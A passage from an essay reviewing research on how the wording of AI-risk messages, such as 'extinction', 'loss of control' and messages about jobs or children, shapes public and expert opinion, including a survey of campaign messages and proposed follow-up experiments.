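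*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an insider's post, welcomed the result but objected to how Hoes had announced it. She had written on social media that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom", a loaded label. The post called this "totally inappropriate" and pointed out that any bias she had was against the people her finding helped. Readers who saw only the announcement could have missed that the study defends people who talk about extinction against a common accusation.

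### Which AI messages move people

Campaigners have also tested which warnings work best. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025, almost a year before Coxon's resignation. The two lead researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand rules for AI. Their colleagues came from Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations.

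One experiment tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six themes.

This method forces people to choose between messages, unlike the rating scales in the Zurich study, but it shows only how strong each message is compared with the others. A message can come last and still persuade many people, so the data don't fully support the conclusion that existential risk is "ineffective". Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to describe a danger. Without one sentence about an AI therapist, the average for the mental health theme rose to zero, meaning that people picked its other messages as best about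 as often as worst. A different sentence about extinction might have changed the average for existential risk too.

Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death and find AI takeover hard to relate to their own lives, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that either mechanism applies to AI. They advise campaigning on jobs and children, then using the resulting laws, such as those requiring independent audits, to reduce catastrophic risks as well. Job loss is a different harm from extinction, not a euphemism for it, but a campaigner who mainly fears extinction and mentions only jobs still leaves out the main fear, which Soares advised against. The former PauseAI staff member had tried recruiting people through other complaints, without success.

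Neither the Zurich nor the Seismic study swapped one term for another in an otherwise identical message, so they can't show whether readers react differently to "loss of control" than to "extinction". AI Impacts' survey of researchers came closer to such a test. Changing the question doubled the typical estimate, but the two questions also described different outcomes.

A direct test could use the design of the torture experiment. Two randomly assigned groups would read the same sentence from a government report, except that one version would say "loss of control" and the other "AI that nobody can switch off". Both groups would estimate how many people might die, then read the full definition and estimate again. If the first group's estimate started lower but caught up after the definition, the official term didn't convey information that the definition supplied. If it stayed lower, the term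 was making the danger sound milder even to readers who knew the definition.

Researchers have also used large collections of text to study how people commonly talk about AI. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals, some in 2021 and others in 2023. They found three recurring debates: how developers create AI, whether AI is a tool or something more like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down. The second debate resembles the division Field found among experts.

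Anthis and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage, which found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hopes for its use in healthcare. But a phrase can be common because journalists like it, a company's press office repeats it or critics keep attacking it. The conservative think tanks' preference for "global warming" looked like a deliberate tactic in 2010, but within a decade experimenters could no longer find the effect on belief that would have made the tactic useful.

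### Legislators, lasting opinion and experts

Legislators differ from survey respondents in ways that change how wording affects them. Aides and lobbyists tell them what a bill covers, and Walker's results suggest that such details should weaken the influence of a mild name. But legislators also need the trust of their own side, which they can gain by using its loaded terms, whatever they privately think. They also consider how much voters care about an issue. Trippenbach and colleagues note that Americans broadly favour strong regulation of AI but rank AI low among the country's problems, so a message that increases public support for a law may do little to get it passed.

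Most of these experiments recorded people's opinions shortly after they read one version of a text, with nobody arguing for the other, so it is hard to tell whether those opinions last. Axios points out that hearing "emergency" for months might build support for action or make some people stop listening. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people again later, after they had also heard the opponents' words.

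The experiments are weakest as evidence about debate among experts, partly because many insiders already know what the terms are supposed to mean. More importantly, the experiments measured how listeners judge a description, whereas the candour claim is about what speakers are willing to propose. To test that claim, researchers could ask small groups of AI safety staff to plan for a careless competitor that is close to building superintelligence. They would ask half the groups for "pivotal acts" and the other half for ways to stop the competitor, "by force if necessary". They would then count the options each group raised and how often anyone specified who would act and who might get hurt. Participants would also have to believe that their employers might read the transcript, since mild wording is supposed to protect people who have something to lose.
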